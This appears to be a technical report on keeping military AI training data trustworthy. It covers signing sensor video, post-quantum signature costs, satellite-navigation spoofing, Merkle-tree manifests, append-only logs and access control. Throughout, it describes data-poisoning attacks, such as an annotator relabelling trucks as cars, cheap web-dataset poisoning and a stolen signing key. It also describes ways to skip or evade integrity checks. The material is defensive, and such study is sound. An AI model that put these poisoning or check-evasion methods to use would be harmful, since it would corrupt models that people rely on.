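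Neither method protects against an enemy who has captured a working camera. The captor may not need to extract the key, because if they can disconnect the image sensor and feed their own video into the circuit board, the chip will sign it. Placing a decoy in front of the lens is even easier. Even after the authority revokes the certificate, the captor can sign a new recording with last month's date. The base can catch this by keeping its own log of when each record arrives and treating any file as suspect if it arrives after the capture but carries an earlier date. If nobody knows when the enemy reached the camera, the team has to pick a cautious date and discard everything that arrived after it.

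Another defence is to erase the key before the enemy can use it. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Approved Encryption for Unmanned Systems* (2015) lists tamper protection and several ways to wipe keys remotely among an unmanned system's needs. This is a manufacturer's product page, so it is evidence that such equipment was on sale but little evidence of how many sensors have it. One of the features is "Heartbeat Signal Zeroize", a name that suggests the device wipes its keys when a regular signal stops arriving. If so, an enemy might be able to make uncompromised sensors wipe their keys by jamming the signal, and the army would have to decide how long a sensor should wait without a signal before wiping them.

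### The cost of signing video

FIPS 204 defines ML-DSA, a signature scheme based on an earlier one called CRYSTALS-Dilithium and meant to withstand quantum computers. Its signatures are large. In the middle-strength version, ML-DSA-65, each takes 3,309 bytes. Signing every frame at 30 frames a second adds:

3,309 bytes × 8 bits × 30 = 794,160 bits per second

That is about 0.8 megabits per second. If the camera instead combines the hashes of all the frames in a ten-second segment and signs once, it adds:

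3,309 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10 = 2,647 bits per second

However, ML-DSA-65 isn't strong enough for US national security systems, which have to use ML-DSA-87, according to *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026), a presentation by the head of NSA's work on quantum resistance. For comparison, the last row of the table gives ECDSA P-384, an older scheme that a large quantum computer could break.

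| Scheme | Signature size | Every frame | Every ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 794 kilobits/s | 2.6 kilobits/s |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 1,110 kilobits/s | 3.7 kilobits/s |
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 bytes | 23 kilobits/s | 0.08 kilobits/s |

Signing every frame of a 4-megabit-per-second video stream with ML-DSA-87 adds 28 per cent to the data sent, while signing once every ten seconds adds less than 0.1 per cent.

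Signing also takes an unpredictable amount of time. The chip produces a candidate signature, checks whether releasing it would reveal information about the private key, and starts again if it would. NIST puts the average for ML-DSA-87 at 3.85 attempts, so about one signature in twenty needs more than ten. A camera that signs every frame has 33 milliseconds for each, so its chip must be fast enough to meet that limit even when a signature takes far more attempts than average.

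Signing once per 300-frame segment requires fewer signatures than signing every frame, but it leaves more video unverifiable when data goes missing. If one frame fails to arrive, the base can't recompute the combined hash, so it can't verify the other 299. If the link fails seven seconds into a ten-second segment, the signature never arrives and the base can't verify any of those seven seconds. If every frame were signed, the base would lose only the missing frames. Losing ten seconds of empty road matters little, but a lost segment might contain the only footage anyone has of a new launcher.

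A good compromise is for the camera to send the 300 separate frame hashes along with the signature, so that the base can check each surviving frame on its own. NIST requires a hash of at least 512 bits (64 bytes) to keep the full strength of ML-DSA-87, so the common SHA-256 is too short. The 300 hashes add 15.4 kilobits per second, which brings the total with the signature to about 19, less than 2 per cent of the data that signing every frame would add. A Merkle tree, which arranges hashes in layers, can reduce this further when the base needs to check only a few frames. The camera should also keep the signed record and send it again if the link fails, because the base cannot use the hashes to authenticate frames without it.

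### The Predator interception

In December 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that militants in Iraq had been capturing live video from American Predator drones. Small Wars Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009) reproduces the opening of the story. Some drones sent video over an unprotected link, and Shiite fighters intercepted it with programs such as SkyGrabber, which cost as little as $25.95. The Christian Science Monitor's *SkyGrabber* describes the program as a way to grab music and videos that other people are downloading.

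According to The Daily Beast's *Iraqi Insurgents Hack Drones* (2009), officials in Washington had known about the flaw since the 1990s but had not expected enemies in the region to work out how to use it. The article reports no evidence that the insurgents controlled the drones or interfered with their flights. Military officials also told The Christian Science Monitor that the insurgents had been unable to disrupt the video feeds. The video was no longer secret, but none of these reports describes any altered footage. To change what the operators saw, the insurgents would have had to transmit a convincing signal of their own, which is much harder than intercepting one.

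On the day the story appeared, an unnamed defence official said the problem had been fixed, according to *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009), but The Christian Science Monitor wrote that the Pentagon was still taking steps to encrypt the video. The Department of Defense's *Encryption of Imagery Transmitted by Airborne Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Control Communications* (2011), a formal rule issued in July 2011, requires airborne systems to encrypt the still and moving images they transmit wirelessly. It also covers the control links of unmanned aircraft. An unencrypted video link would now break written policy, though the rule doesn't prove that every drone complies.

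In 2009 an intruder on the link could learn what the operators were watching at that moment. Armed forces may now put the same sort of video into a training set, so a new link needs the authentication tag as much as the encryption.

### False satellite-navigation signals

Cryptography in the camera protects the time and place in each record only after the camera has determined them. Most outdoor sensors get both from a satellite navigation receiver, which calculates them from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with imitations. An attacker can adjust the timing of the imitations to make the receiver calculate a false position or time, which is known as spoofing. The camera then signs a record containing the false values, and the record passes every check at the base.

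Drone footage is particularly vulnerable to spoofed positions and times. Suppose annotators label vehicles partly by comparing the drone's position with a map of known enemy sites. An error of two kilometres could place a column of friendly trucks inside an enemy depot, and the annotators might label them as enemy vehicles. If a team separates its training and test recordings by date, a false date can put a recording in the wrong set. If an attacker sets the camera's clock back by a week, the base may also reject good new recordings as too old.

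A fixed camera is easier to protect because staff at the base already know where it is and can ignore the satellite position. The camera can also compare satellite time with its own clock. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day, so a jump of an hour stands out, but an attacker who shifts the time by one second a day might escape notice. Segment numbers don't depend on satellites, so they preserve the order of the recordings even when the times are wrong.

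Drones need other checks on their reported position, such as comparing it with readings from onboard motion sensors or with landmarks in the video. Military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals, which an enemy can't imitate without the key. An enemy can still mislead the receiver by recording the real signals and rebroadcasting them after a delay. Including the signal strengths and the internal clock reading in the signed record gives analysts evidence to examine if they later suspect spoofing.

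### The US timetable for quantum-resistant cryptography

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which most certificates and signatures use today. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) divides the danger into "harvest now, decrypt later" and "trust now, forge later". An adversary can already store encrypted drone video to decrypt later. Forgery can't begin until the quantum computer exists, but an attacker could then impersonate any signer whose public key people still trust, as IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) explains. For example, someone in the 2040s might forge a recording from sensor 114 dated 2027. The owners of a training archive can prevent this by signing a manifest of its contents with a quantum-resistant scheme while the old signatures are still trustworthy.

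NSA sets the rules for US national security systems, which include classified networks, weapon systems and most other systems that DoD runs. Its list of approved algorithms, CNSA 2.0, includes ML-KEM-1024 for agreeing on keys, AES-256 for encryption, SHA-384 or SHA-512 for hashes and ML-DSA-87 for signatures. For signing software and firmware (the basic software built into a device), the list also includes two hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS. Each private key in these schemes can make only a limited number of signatures, and the signer must keep track of which parts of the key it has used. This is manageable for a manufacturer that signs a few releases a year, but much harder for a camera that signs 8,640 segments a day and sometimes loses power.

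From 1 January 2027, new commercial equipment for national security systems must be able to use quantum-resistant algorithms. NSA (2026) repeated this requirement in October and added that older systems that can't use these algorithms must be phased out by 2030. Stern says all national security systems should be quantum-resistant by 2031, four years earlier than the 2035 goal the US government set in 2022. These dates are defaults, and some types of product may have different ones.

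Stern also points out that signatures have to change over more completely than encryption. If 99 per cent of devices have switched, about 98 per cent of the links between pairs of devices are safe from later decryption (0.99 × 0.99). But as long as the base accepts old certificates from even a few cameras, an attacker who can forge the old authority's signature can make a certificate in the name of any camera on the network. The army has to revoke the old certificates, or let them expire, before it gets any protection from quantum forgery.

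On 2 December 2026, NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of these systems to speed up immediately. NSA (2026) singles out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, because owners may be unable to update them after buying the equipment. A camera with an old public key in read-only memory will trust that key until someone replaces the camera. The agency also wants buyers to make sure equipment has enough memory and processing power for future algorithms.

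The announcement followed several discoveries by AI companies. Anthropic had just published a new quantum attack on structured lattices, the type of mathematics that underlies both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of outside cryptographers, concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones. 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break even the weakest versions of the two standards. The group expects improvements to the attack and recommends using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and building systems in which engineers can replace a scheme quickly.

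NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said jointly that the companies' discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that it was unclear whether the agencies had Anthropic's result in mind, and that NSA's new guidance leaves the lattice standards unchanged. ML-DSA-87 is therefore still the scheme to ask for when buying sensors, but being able to replace it has become more important.

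The head of the security company Artemis told gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, that 95 per cent of the certificates it sees among its customers still use 2,048-bit RSA and that none are quantum-resistant. Those customers may not resemble military networks, but in March 2026 DoD was also still planning to set up its own quantum-resistant root certificate authority during 2027. A camera that the army buys in January could meet the new purchasing rule and still have to wait months for a quantum-resistant certificate.

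## Detecting changes to stored training data

A recording may stay in storage for years after it reaches the base, while annotators, data engineers, administrators and backup programs work with it. Encryption can keep outsiders from reading it. The training team has to check hashes and signatures before every training run to find out whether someone with access has changed it.

### Encryption at rest, key management and deletion

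A storage system that encrypts data at rest scrambles everything it writes to its drives, so a thief who steals a drive cannot read it. Joint guidance issued in May 2025 by the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain recommends AES-256 encryption and storage devices that meet the US standard FIPS 140-3 (NSA, 2025).

Encryption does not protect a stolen drive if the key is stored unprotected on it. Large systems therefore use two levels of keys. Each drive or dataset has its own data key, and a master key encrypts the data keys. The master key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. When a storage server starts, it authenticates itself to the module, which decrypts the data key for it. To replace the master key, administrators only have to re-encrypt the data keys, which are 32 bytes each, and not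 the video. If the module fails and nobody has a backup of the master key, the whole archive is lost.

The key that signs datasets should be kept in a separate module from the storage servers' encryption keys, because the servers need those keys all day, while the owner of a dataset needs the signing key only to release a new version.

An enemy who recovered a discarded drive could count the examples of each vehicle and work out which class would take the fewest false labels to corrupt. NSA advises teams to erase drives before reusing or retiring them, by overwriting, block erase (a command that clears a flash drive's memory cells) or cryptographic erase. In a cryptographic erase, the owner destroys the encryption key and leaves the encrypted data on the drive. This takes seconds even on a very large drive, but it fails if another copy of the key survives in a backup or on a cloud provider's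 key server.

NSA's guidance refers readers to the 2014 edition of NIST's deletion guidelines. NIST has since replaced that edition with *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025). According to NIST (2025), the new edition has more advice on destroying encryption keys and on when a team can rely on keys that someone else manages.

### Why a valid login defeats disk encryption

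Drive encryption does not detect false labels saved by someone with a valid login. Suppose an annotator logs in and opens the label file, which the drive decrypts. The annotator relabels 48 trucks as cars and saves the file, and the drive encrypts the false labels with the same key as the true ones. Someone who stole the annotator's password could do the same.

Companies that sell this equipment describe the limit themselves. Cigent, which makes encrypted drives, explains that users can access the data once they log in. According to Curtiss-Wright, which makes military storage, NSA's design package for storing classified data on commercial products deals with access while a device is switched off or nobody has logged in.

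Disk encryption may not detect changes made by someone who never logs in, because, like link encryption, it may lack an authentication tag. Common Criteria's *PP-Module for File Encryption*, a set of requirements for evaluating encryption products, treats data authentication as a separate, optional function. An attacker who can write to the encrypted drive could also undo a correction to the labels by restoring an older copy of the label file. Authenticated encryption alone doesn't prevent this, because the old copy still has a valid tag.

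Intruders can also gain access to a whole platform rather than a single account. In November 2026 Reuters reported that hackers had reached the "control plane" of Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. A control plane is the software administrators use to run everything else on a platform. The hackers got in earlier that year, and the Air Force discovered them only during a later upgrade, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026). They reportedly compromised no classified or mission-critical systems, and the article does not mention any altered training data. After a break-in like this, the owners of a dataset would need to know which of their files had changed over a period of months. A signed list of hashes from before the break-in would let them find out quickly.

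### Building a signed Merkle tree

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many records into a single hash, called the root. A team can build one for Dahme's vehicle sounds and check it later as follows, where H is a hash function such as SHA-256.

1. Hash each audio file and each spectrogram.
2. For each clip, compute a leaf: H("leaf", identifier, label, audio hash, spectrogram hash).
3. Sort the leaves by identifier and combine them in pairs: H("node", left, right). Combine the results in pairs, and repeat until only the root is left.
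4. Sign the root together with the dataset's name, version, date and number of records.
5. Before training, check the signature, compute the root again from the files that the training program will use, and stop if the two roots differ.

The leaf follows Dahme's design, except for the word at the front. The hash has to cover the label as well as the spectrogram, because relabelling leaves the spectrogram unchanged. Dahme's table of defences lists a hash of the spectrogram files as a way to detect relabelling, but that hash would still match.

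The prefixes "leaf" and "node" prevent an attacker from passing off a combined hash as a record. Ali and Cassioli (2026) describe such prefixes as a standard safeguard in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*. The fields also need separators or fixed lengths. Without them, clip 12 with label code 3 and clip 1 with label code 23 would both begin with "123".

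A small example with four clips shows how a changed label reaches the root. Real hashes are too long for this, so the leaves here are the two-digit numbers 41, 17, 62 and 85. Each pair combines into the last two digits of 7 times the left number plus 3 times the right. The first pair gives 7 × 41 + 3 × 17 = 338, which becomes 38. If someone changes the label of clip 3 from "truck" to "car", its leaf changes from 62 to 09.

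| | Original | After relabelling clip 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 | 41 | 41 |
| Leaf 2 | 17 | 17 |
| Leaf 3 | 62 | **09** |
| Leaf 4 | 85 | 85 |
| Leaves 1 and 2 combined | 38 | 38 |
| Leaves 3 and 4 combined | 89 | **18** |
| Root | 33 | **20** |

The signature covers a root of 33, so the training program stops. With two-digit hashes, an attacker could find a false record that gives the right leaf in about a hundred tries. With SHA-256 it would take about 2²⁵⁶ tries, more than any computer could make.

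### Checking one record without the others

An outside auditor may need to confirm that clip 3 was labelled as a truck in the signed dataset, without permission to see the other clips. The owner gives the auditor clip 3, the signed root and two other hashes, 85 and 38. The auditor computes the clip's leaf hash, 62, combines it with 85 to get 89, then combines 38 with 89 to get 33, which matches the signed root.

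The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. A tree with n records has log₂ n levels, rounded up:

9,600 records: log₂ 9,600 = 13.2, so 14 hashes × 32 bytes = 448 bytes

10,000,000 records: log₂ 10,000,000 = 23.3, so 24 hashes × 32 bytes = 768 bytes

By comparison, the full list of leaf hashes would take 307 kilobytes for the smaller dataset and 320 megabytes for the larger. With SHA-384, the shorter of the two hashes that CNSA 2.0 allows, the two proofs grow to 672 and 1,152 bytes.

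These proofs can reveal a neighbouring clip's label, because one of the hashes in the auditor's proof is that clip's leaf. An auditor who has the clip's files from somewhere else can try all six labels to see which one produces the leaf. Hashing a secret random number into each leaf prevents this. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses a random number in the same way to hide the data behind a hash that the data's owner publishes.

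Signing the number of records also makes it possible to detect duplicated records that leave the root unchanged. When a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, many programs combine the last one with itself. With 9,600 clips, this first happens at the level with 75 hashes, each of which covers 128 clips. An attacker could therefore add a second copy of the last 128 clips, doubling their weight in training, without changing the root. The dataset would then contain 128 more clips than the signed count.

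### Finding what changed

When the check fails, the root doesn't show which record changed. Ali and Cassioli's program finds the record by building a second tree from an authentic copy of the dataset and comparing the two. In their tests on small files, it detected every change and pinpointed each single altered value. In their example, a team has already trained a model on a partner's data when it finds that the roots don't match. A little retraining may be enough if only the labels in rows 412 and 890 are different, but thousands of different labels would be a serious incident.

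Each leaf included its row number, so inserting one row made the program report that all the later rows had changed. Using permanent clip identifiers instead of row numbers avoids this problem.

Ali and Cassioli acknowledge that a signed list of hashes would locate a single change just as well as a hash tree. For a team that always has the whole dataset, such a list is simpler and good enough. A tree is worth the added complexity when other people have to check single records, or when the list becomes too large to share easily.

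### What the checks cost

Hashing takes little computing time. *snaproot* (2026) measured SHA-256 at about 0.8 gigabytes per second on an ordinary server, or roughly a millisecond for a 1-megabyte file. If each of Dahme's clips took up 1 megabyte, hashing all 9,600 would take about ten seconds. The 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage would come to about 900 terabytes at 4 megabits per second. A single hashing process would need 13 days, and a hundred running in parallel would need about three hours if the storage system could supply the data that fast.

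Locating a change more precisely takes longer. Ali and Cassioli hashed a table of 800 rows and 10 columns in 995 milliseconds when they hashed every cell separately, and in 98 milliseconds when they hashed whole rows. At those speeds, a table with ten million rows would take about three and a half hours to hash by cell and 20 minutes by row. Label files have short rows, so hashing whole rows makes more sense for them.

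Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, measured how much time it takes to check data every time a training program loads it. They check this often because insiders can tamper with files after an earlier check, and they cite an intern who sabotaged AI models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. With conventional software on an ordinary processor, the checks took up 41 per cent of the time spent loading and preparing a set of small images, and 76 per cent for a set of texts. When the graphics processor did the hashing, the figures fell to 13 and 5 per cent. The effect on a whole training run would be smaller, because these figures cover only the time spent loading and preparing data.

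The extra storage came to 6.5 per cent for the images and 5 per cent for the texts. Each image was only 3,072 bytes, so the addition was about 200 bytes per image. The same 200 bytes would be 0.02 per cent of a 1-megabyte recording.

Training programs shuffle their data, so Gan and Ghodsi add up the hashes so that the total is the same in any order. The total is complete only after the program has read the whole dataset once. By then the model has already learned from any false examples, so if the check fails, the team has to throw the model away. Gan and Ghodsi describe hashing the raw image, with the label stored alongside, so a team worried about relabelling would need to include the label in the hash.

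A sensible alternative is to check the signature on the full list of leaves before training, keep the list in memory and compare each record with it as the record loads. The program can stop at the first record that does not match. This also detects a file swapped between the signature check and the training run.

### Recording legitimate changes

Datasets change for good reasons, as when annotators correct mistakes, engineers crop images, or owners delete material they no longer need. NSA asks for signatures on both originals and revisions. It also advises teams that keep a cropped, resized or flipped image to store it as a new entry with a description of the change.

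If an engineer overwrites a drone photograph with a cropped copy, the sensor's signature no longer matches and nobody can check the crop against the original. If the crop is saved as a separate entry, that entry can include the original's hash and the exact crop settings. A reviewer can then repeat the crop with the same software and compare the result's hash with that of the saved crop. NSA's advice doesn't cover temporary changes, such as the random flips that many training programs apply to images as they load them. A manifest can't reveal tampering with these changes, so their safety depends on the training code.

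NSA also recommends an append-only log, meaning one to which people can add entries but in which they can't alter or remove old ones. For a corrected label, an entry could contain:

entry n = date, clip identifier, old leaf, new leaf, reason, annotator's signature, hash of entry n − 1

Anyone who alters an entry in the log has to recompute every later entry, as with the camera's linked records. An administrator with full control of the log could do that, and with a stolen key could also replace the signatures. But the hash of the newest entry would change, so a second organisation that receives this hash every day would notice. Dahme suggests publishing dataset roots in a public log, on a blockchain or in git, the usual version-control system for code. An administrator can rewrite a git history, so git also needs a copy outside the administrator's control.

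*AuditWeave* (2026) found that adding an entry to a log with linked hashes took 22 microseconds, about 93 times as long as adding one to a plain list. At that rate, a single processor core could still record ten million entries in under four minutes. Signing each entry would take longer.

NSA acknowledges that owners may need to remove old material. They can do this even if nobody can erase the log, because the log can keep the deleted file's hash and record who deleted the file and why. The log then still shows that an old model was trained on the file, although nobody can look at the file again.

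NSA advises teams to verify the database's certificate before each training run, and to abort the training and audit the whole database if the check fails. NSA doesn't specify what this certificate covers. An ordinary certificate would show that the team had connected to the right server, but not that the records on it were unchanged, so the team should also check the signed root.

### Old records after a signature scheme fails

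If a quantum computer broke an old signature scheme, an attacker could forge a manifest dated 2027, and the signatures would no longer show which manifest was genuine.

An investigator can still use a dated log to identify the genuine root. If the team entered that root in 2027, the investigator can search the log for both roots and will find only the genuine one. The attacker can't insert the false root without changing the hash of every later entry. The attacker also can't easily build a false dataset that gives the genuine root because, as Dahme notes, known quantum attacks on SHA-256 would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps.

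This works only if the log's history doesn't depend on the broken scheme, because otherwise the attacker could forge a complete replacement log. Several organisations can provide independent evidence of the date by storing the log's newest hash when they receive it. A log also protects against a failure of ML-DSA, so it is worth keeping one even after switching to quantum-resistant signatures.

### What content credentials attest

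NSA recommends content credentials, which record the origin and edits of images, video and other media. A signature ties each record to a hash of the content, so verification fails if either the record or the content is changed.

Credentials travel with the file, so they are useful when photographs come from many outside sources and no shared manifest exists. They show that the holder of a particular key made certain statements about the file. This is decent evidence of where a photograph came from if the key belongs to a camera with secure boot, but much weaker evidence if it belongs to an unknown person with editing software.

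Credentials on a photograph don't cover a label stored in a separate table, and they can't reveal that someone has deleted half the truck photographs from the dataset. Software that converts or compresses images may also remove them, so missing credentials are not evidence of tampering. They are best used as extra information when the team decides whether to accept a file.

### The Air Force's "golden record"

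Darek Kitlinski, chief technology officer for the US Air Force's manpower and personnel staff, told a conference in Baltimore, probably in May 2025, that the service was creating a "golden record" of training data. GovCIO Media's *Air Force, Coast Guard Talk Data Security Efforts for AI Development* reports that the Air Force would protect it separately from other training data. It would be a central repository on which different parts of the service could run their models, with monitoring to make sure that "nobody poisons it or changes things".

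A separate master copy lets the team check working copies against it and replace any that have changed. But the article doesn't mention hashes, signatures or an outside log, and Kitlinski was speaking for a personnel office, so the article gives little information about how the Air Force protects sensor recordings. Keeping everything in one place also means a single intrusion could affect many models. The master copy therefore needs a signed manifest stored elsewhere.

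The protected store also works only if staff use it. At the same event, Captain Daniel Rogers, the Coast Guard's deputy chief data and AI officer, said its members had uploaded "terabytes" of data to the commercial version of ChatGPT because they had no tools of their own. If the golden record is slow or awkward to use, engineers could similarly turn to training models on private copies that nobody checks.

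### Data poisoned before the first signature

If 48 trucks are already labeled "car" when the owner signs the dataset, every later check passes. The signature also makes the false labels harder to question, since they are part of the approved version.

A hash detects only changes made after it is computed, as NSA's advice on web data shows. According to the advice, an attacker could buy enough expired domains to poison one large image dataset for as little as $60. If the people who compile the dataset attach a hash to each image, anyone who downloads it later can discard the images that no longer match. Wikipedia, however, publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can make false edits just before a copy is made, and a hash of that copy would not reveal them. Studies suggest that such edits could poison up to 6.5 per cent of the site.

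Signing data earlier leaves less time for tampering. The camera can sign the recording, and each annotator can sign a batch of labels after finishing it. Dahme builds the tree only after the software has made the spectrograms, so the earlier stages need their own signatures, which Dahme's design also includes. NSA tells buyers to check outside data for malicious or inaccurate material "as much as possible" before signing it, but such checks can miss some of it. If someone later discovers false labels, the signatures at least show which account approved them, and the log shows which models to retrain.

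### A stolen signing key

Someone who steals the owner's signing key can relabel the trucks, compute a new root and sign it, and the training program will accept the altered data. Ali and Cassioli assume that nobody has stolen the key, and leave replacing and revoking keys to future work.

The owner can limit the damage from a stolen signing key by requiring signatures from two people who keep their keys in separate modules. The log also helps if the training program accepts only roots that appear in it, because the thief then has to add the false root to the log, where the owner can see that nobody on the team released that version. A program can compare the log with the team's release list every hour. The thief also can't replace versions already in the log, so the team can return to the last one from before the theft. If nobody knows when the theft happened, the team has to go back to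 an earlier version and review every change made since then.

### A verifier that someone skips or alters

Dahme's version of the check prints an error and aborts when the roots differ, but anyone who can edit the training script can delete the lines that call it. An engineer might do this without bad intent, for instance to get past a false alarm before a deadline. An attacker could also make the program check a clean copy of the dataset while the training run loads another one. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the people who run the checks have secure machines.

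A second check on a machine that the training team doesn't control is an easy precaution. Ali and Cassioli wrote separate hashing programs for the owner and the person checking, and tested that both gave identical results. Separate programs are also less likely to share a bug.

An outside check of the stored dataset doesn't prove that the training run used it. *OVIG* (2026) proposes that the owner publish the training rules and the roots of the dataset and starting model before another firm does the training. A committee can then work out the order in which the data should go into the model and repeat parts of the run. *Training Witnesses* (2026) has the trainer record hashes of the data during the run, so that others can later check any piece of it. Without something like this, an intact log could describe a training run that never happened. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* notes that its own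 hashes protect the record but don't prove that anyone carried out the training correctly.

### Too many corrections to review

A correction from an authorised annotator has a valid signature whether or not it's right. Suppose a dataset has ten million labels and annotators correct 1 per cent of them each month. At 30 seconds per correction, reviewing all 100,000 would take 833 hours a month, which is full-time work for about five people. If an attacker had made 48 of the changes, a quick review could easily miss them.

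Frequent corrections to the data also change the root. If the training program compares each day's working copy with the previous day's signed root, the check will fail every day, and people will learn to ignore it. Teams can avoid this by freezing a version of the dataset for each training run and signing only that version, while annotators continue to work on a separate copy.

Reviewers can concentrate on changes that remove examples from rare and dangerous classes. A program that counted label changes by class would immediately reveal Dahme's main attack, which relabeled a quarter of the training trucks as cars. There were about 260 trucks in total, so a person could easily listen to every clip whose "truck" label was about to change.

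An attacker who expects the program to count changes can spread them over several months and accounts, so the program should also keep running totals. Counting will still miss an annotator who labels a new truck as a car from the start, because the log contains no change to count. A second annotator who labels the same clip without seeing the first answer has a good chance of catching the false label.

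## Controlling who can change data, labels and training jobs

An annotator with permission to edit labels can save and sign a false label that passes every check on the stored data. The defence is a set of rules about who may change what and whose agreement they need first. Armed forces already have many access rules, but they wrote most of them to protect secrets rather than to keep out false data.

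### One label edit, step by step

Suppose an annotator at a contractor's office opens clip 3107, hears a truck and sees the label "car".

The annotator logs in by inserting a smart card into the laptop and typing a PIN, so a thief would need both. The card contains a private key and a certificate, like the roadside camera's. The login server sends a random number, the card signs it, and the server checks the signature and confirms that nobody has revoked the certificate. The random number changes with each login, so a recording of one login can't be used for the next. The server then issues a session token, a short-lived pass sent with every later request. Anyone who steals the token can act as the annotator until it expires.

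The laptop has its own certificate, and the server can require proof that the laptop started with approved software and has the latest security updates. These checks block someone who has stolen a card and PIN but has only their own computer. Malware that reaches the approved laptop later can still send edits through the annotator's open session.

When the annotator changes the label to "truck" and presses save, the request goes to a gateway in front of the label store, the policy enforcement point. The gateway passes the details to a separate program, the policy decision point, which applies a rule such as:

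allow the edit if
role = annotator, and
the batch is on this person's work list, and
the batch is still open, and
the person's clearance ≥ the batch's classification, and
the laptop passed its check within the last hour

Keeping the access rule in one program lets engineers update it for all applications with a single change. But anyone who can edit the rule can give themselves access to the whole dataset, so rule changes need at least as much protection as label changes.

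If the request passes, the gateway stores the new label as a signed revision, using a database account that can't delete the old one. It also records the change, the laptop and the version of the rule in the append-only log. The log should include refusals too, because someone should call an annotator who tries to open forty closed batches and ask why.

An annotator who wanted to change a label from "truck" to "car" would follow exactly the same steps, none of which involves listening to the clip.

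### Roles, attributes and least privilege

Role-based access control is the simplest way to write such a rule. An administrator gives each person a role, such as annotator or data engineer, and each role has a list of permissions. This system is easy to audit because a list of annotators is also a list of the people who can edit labels. But a plain annotator role covers every label in the dataset. If a team divided Dahme's 9,600 clips into 48 batches and wanted separate annotators and reviewers for each, it would need 96 roles, and an administrator would have to assign and revoke them as batches opened and closed.

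Attribute-based access control decides access using facts about the person, the file, the device and the time. The rule above works this way, with the role as one fact among several, and it covers all 48 batches without any new roles. However, there is no list of who has access, so finding out means running the rule against every person and every file. The rule also depends on accurate facts. If an annotator left the project in March and nobody updated the work list, the account may still work in June.

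For a rare class, the size of the team limits how far least privilege can go. Dahme's training set had about 182 trucks, so if the annotators share them evenly, each can mislabel only a certain number:

4 annotators: 182 ÷ 4 ≈ 45 trucks each

20 annotators: 182 ÷ 20 ≈ 9 trucks each

In a team of four, one person could almost reach Dahme's 48 false labels by changing only the clips in their own batches. In a team of 20, one person could reach about nine, and Dahme did not test whether so few would do any harm. Spreading the work across a larger team gives this protection only if clips are assigned at random. If the team sends all the heavy vehicles to its one expert on them, that expert can relabel every truck.

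### Separation of duties and a second person's approval

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, annotators might label clips but have no power to edit the test labels, release a dataset or start a training run. When one labeller changed 48 labels, this separation would have made the damage easier to find, because the test trucks would have kept their true labels and per-class scores would have exposed the errors. It would not have stopped the labeller from making the changes, and the next training run a colleague started would still have used the false labels.

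Requiring a second person to approve each change would probably have exposed the labeller before training. Suppose the reviewer is careless and notices only one false label in ten. The chance that all 48 get through is:

0.9⁴⁸ ≈ 0.006

The reviewer therefore has a better than 99 per cent chance of noticing at least one bad edit, but on average about 43 of the 48 still get through. The approval is useful mainly if finding one bad edit leads the team to suspend the account and recheck everything it has changed. If the team only corrects the label the reviewer noticed, the attack may well succeed.

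This calculation assumes that the reviewer considers each edit separately. The check fails if the reviewer accepts 500 corrections with one click or is part of the plot. An administrator who can create accounts might also use a second account to approve their own edits. The approval has to cover the exact clip, old label and new label, or someone could alter the edit after the reviewer approves it.

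Approving changes to existing labels does not check the labels on new clips, so these still need an independent second label. Labeling all of Dahme's clips a second time would take 80 hours at 30 seconds each, which is manageable. A team with half a million hours of drone footage would have to limit second labels to places and dates where the rare targets are likely to appear.

| Control | Outsider with a stolen password | Annotator acting alone |
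|---|---|---|
| Smart card and PIN | Stops the edits | No effect |
| Device check | Stops the edits from an unknown computer | No effect |
| Annotator role alone | No effect | No effect |
| Access to assigned batches only | Fewer trucks within reach | Fewer trucks within reach |
| Separation of duties | Protects the test labels | Protects the test labels |
| Second person's approval | Likely to expose the edits | Likely to expose the edits |
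| Log | Evidence afterwards | Evidence afterwards |

DoD's AI cybersecurity guide includes all of these access controls in some form, but it mostly just names them and lets each programme select those that are appropriate and feasible. A programme could therefore follow the guide and still reject a second reviewer as too expensive.

### Why classification does not protect integrity

Everyone who can reach a dataset on a secret network should have a security clearance, but a clearance is a judgement about whether someone can keep secrets. It isn't evidence that they can tell two rocket launchers apart, or that the photographs they import are genuine. Similarly, a photograph's classification reflects the harm that disclosure would cause, not whether its label is correct.

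In the early 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the American research organisation MITRE, set out rules for a computer shared by people with different clearances. Give every person or program p, and every file f, a secrecy level S. Then:

p may read f only if S(p) ≥ S(f)

p may write to f only if S(f) ≥ S(p)

These secrecy rules are often shortened to "no read up, no write down". The ban on writing down stops someone with a secret clearance, or malware running in their account, from copying secrets into an unclassified file. Neither rule stops people from writing to files above their clearance, so taken literally, the rules would let an uncleared person edit the labels in a secret dataset without being able to read it. Real systems add extra restrictions to prevent this.

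A few years later Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, turned the rules around. Everything gets an integrity level I, which ranks how far the organisation trusts it:

p may read f only if I(f) ≥ I(p)

p may write to f only if I(p) ≥ I(f)

A trusted program may not take in untrusted data, and an untrusted person may not change trusted data.

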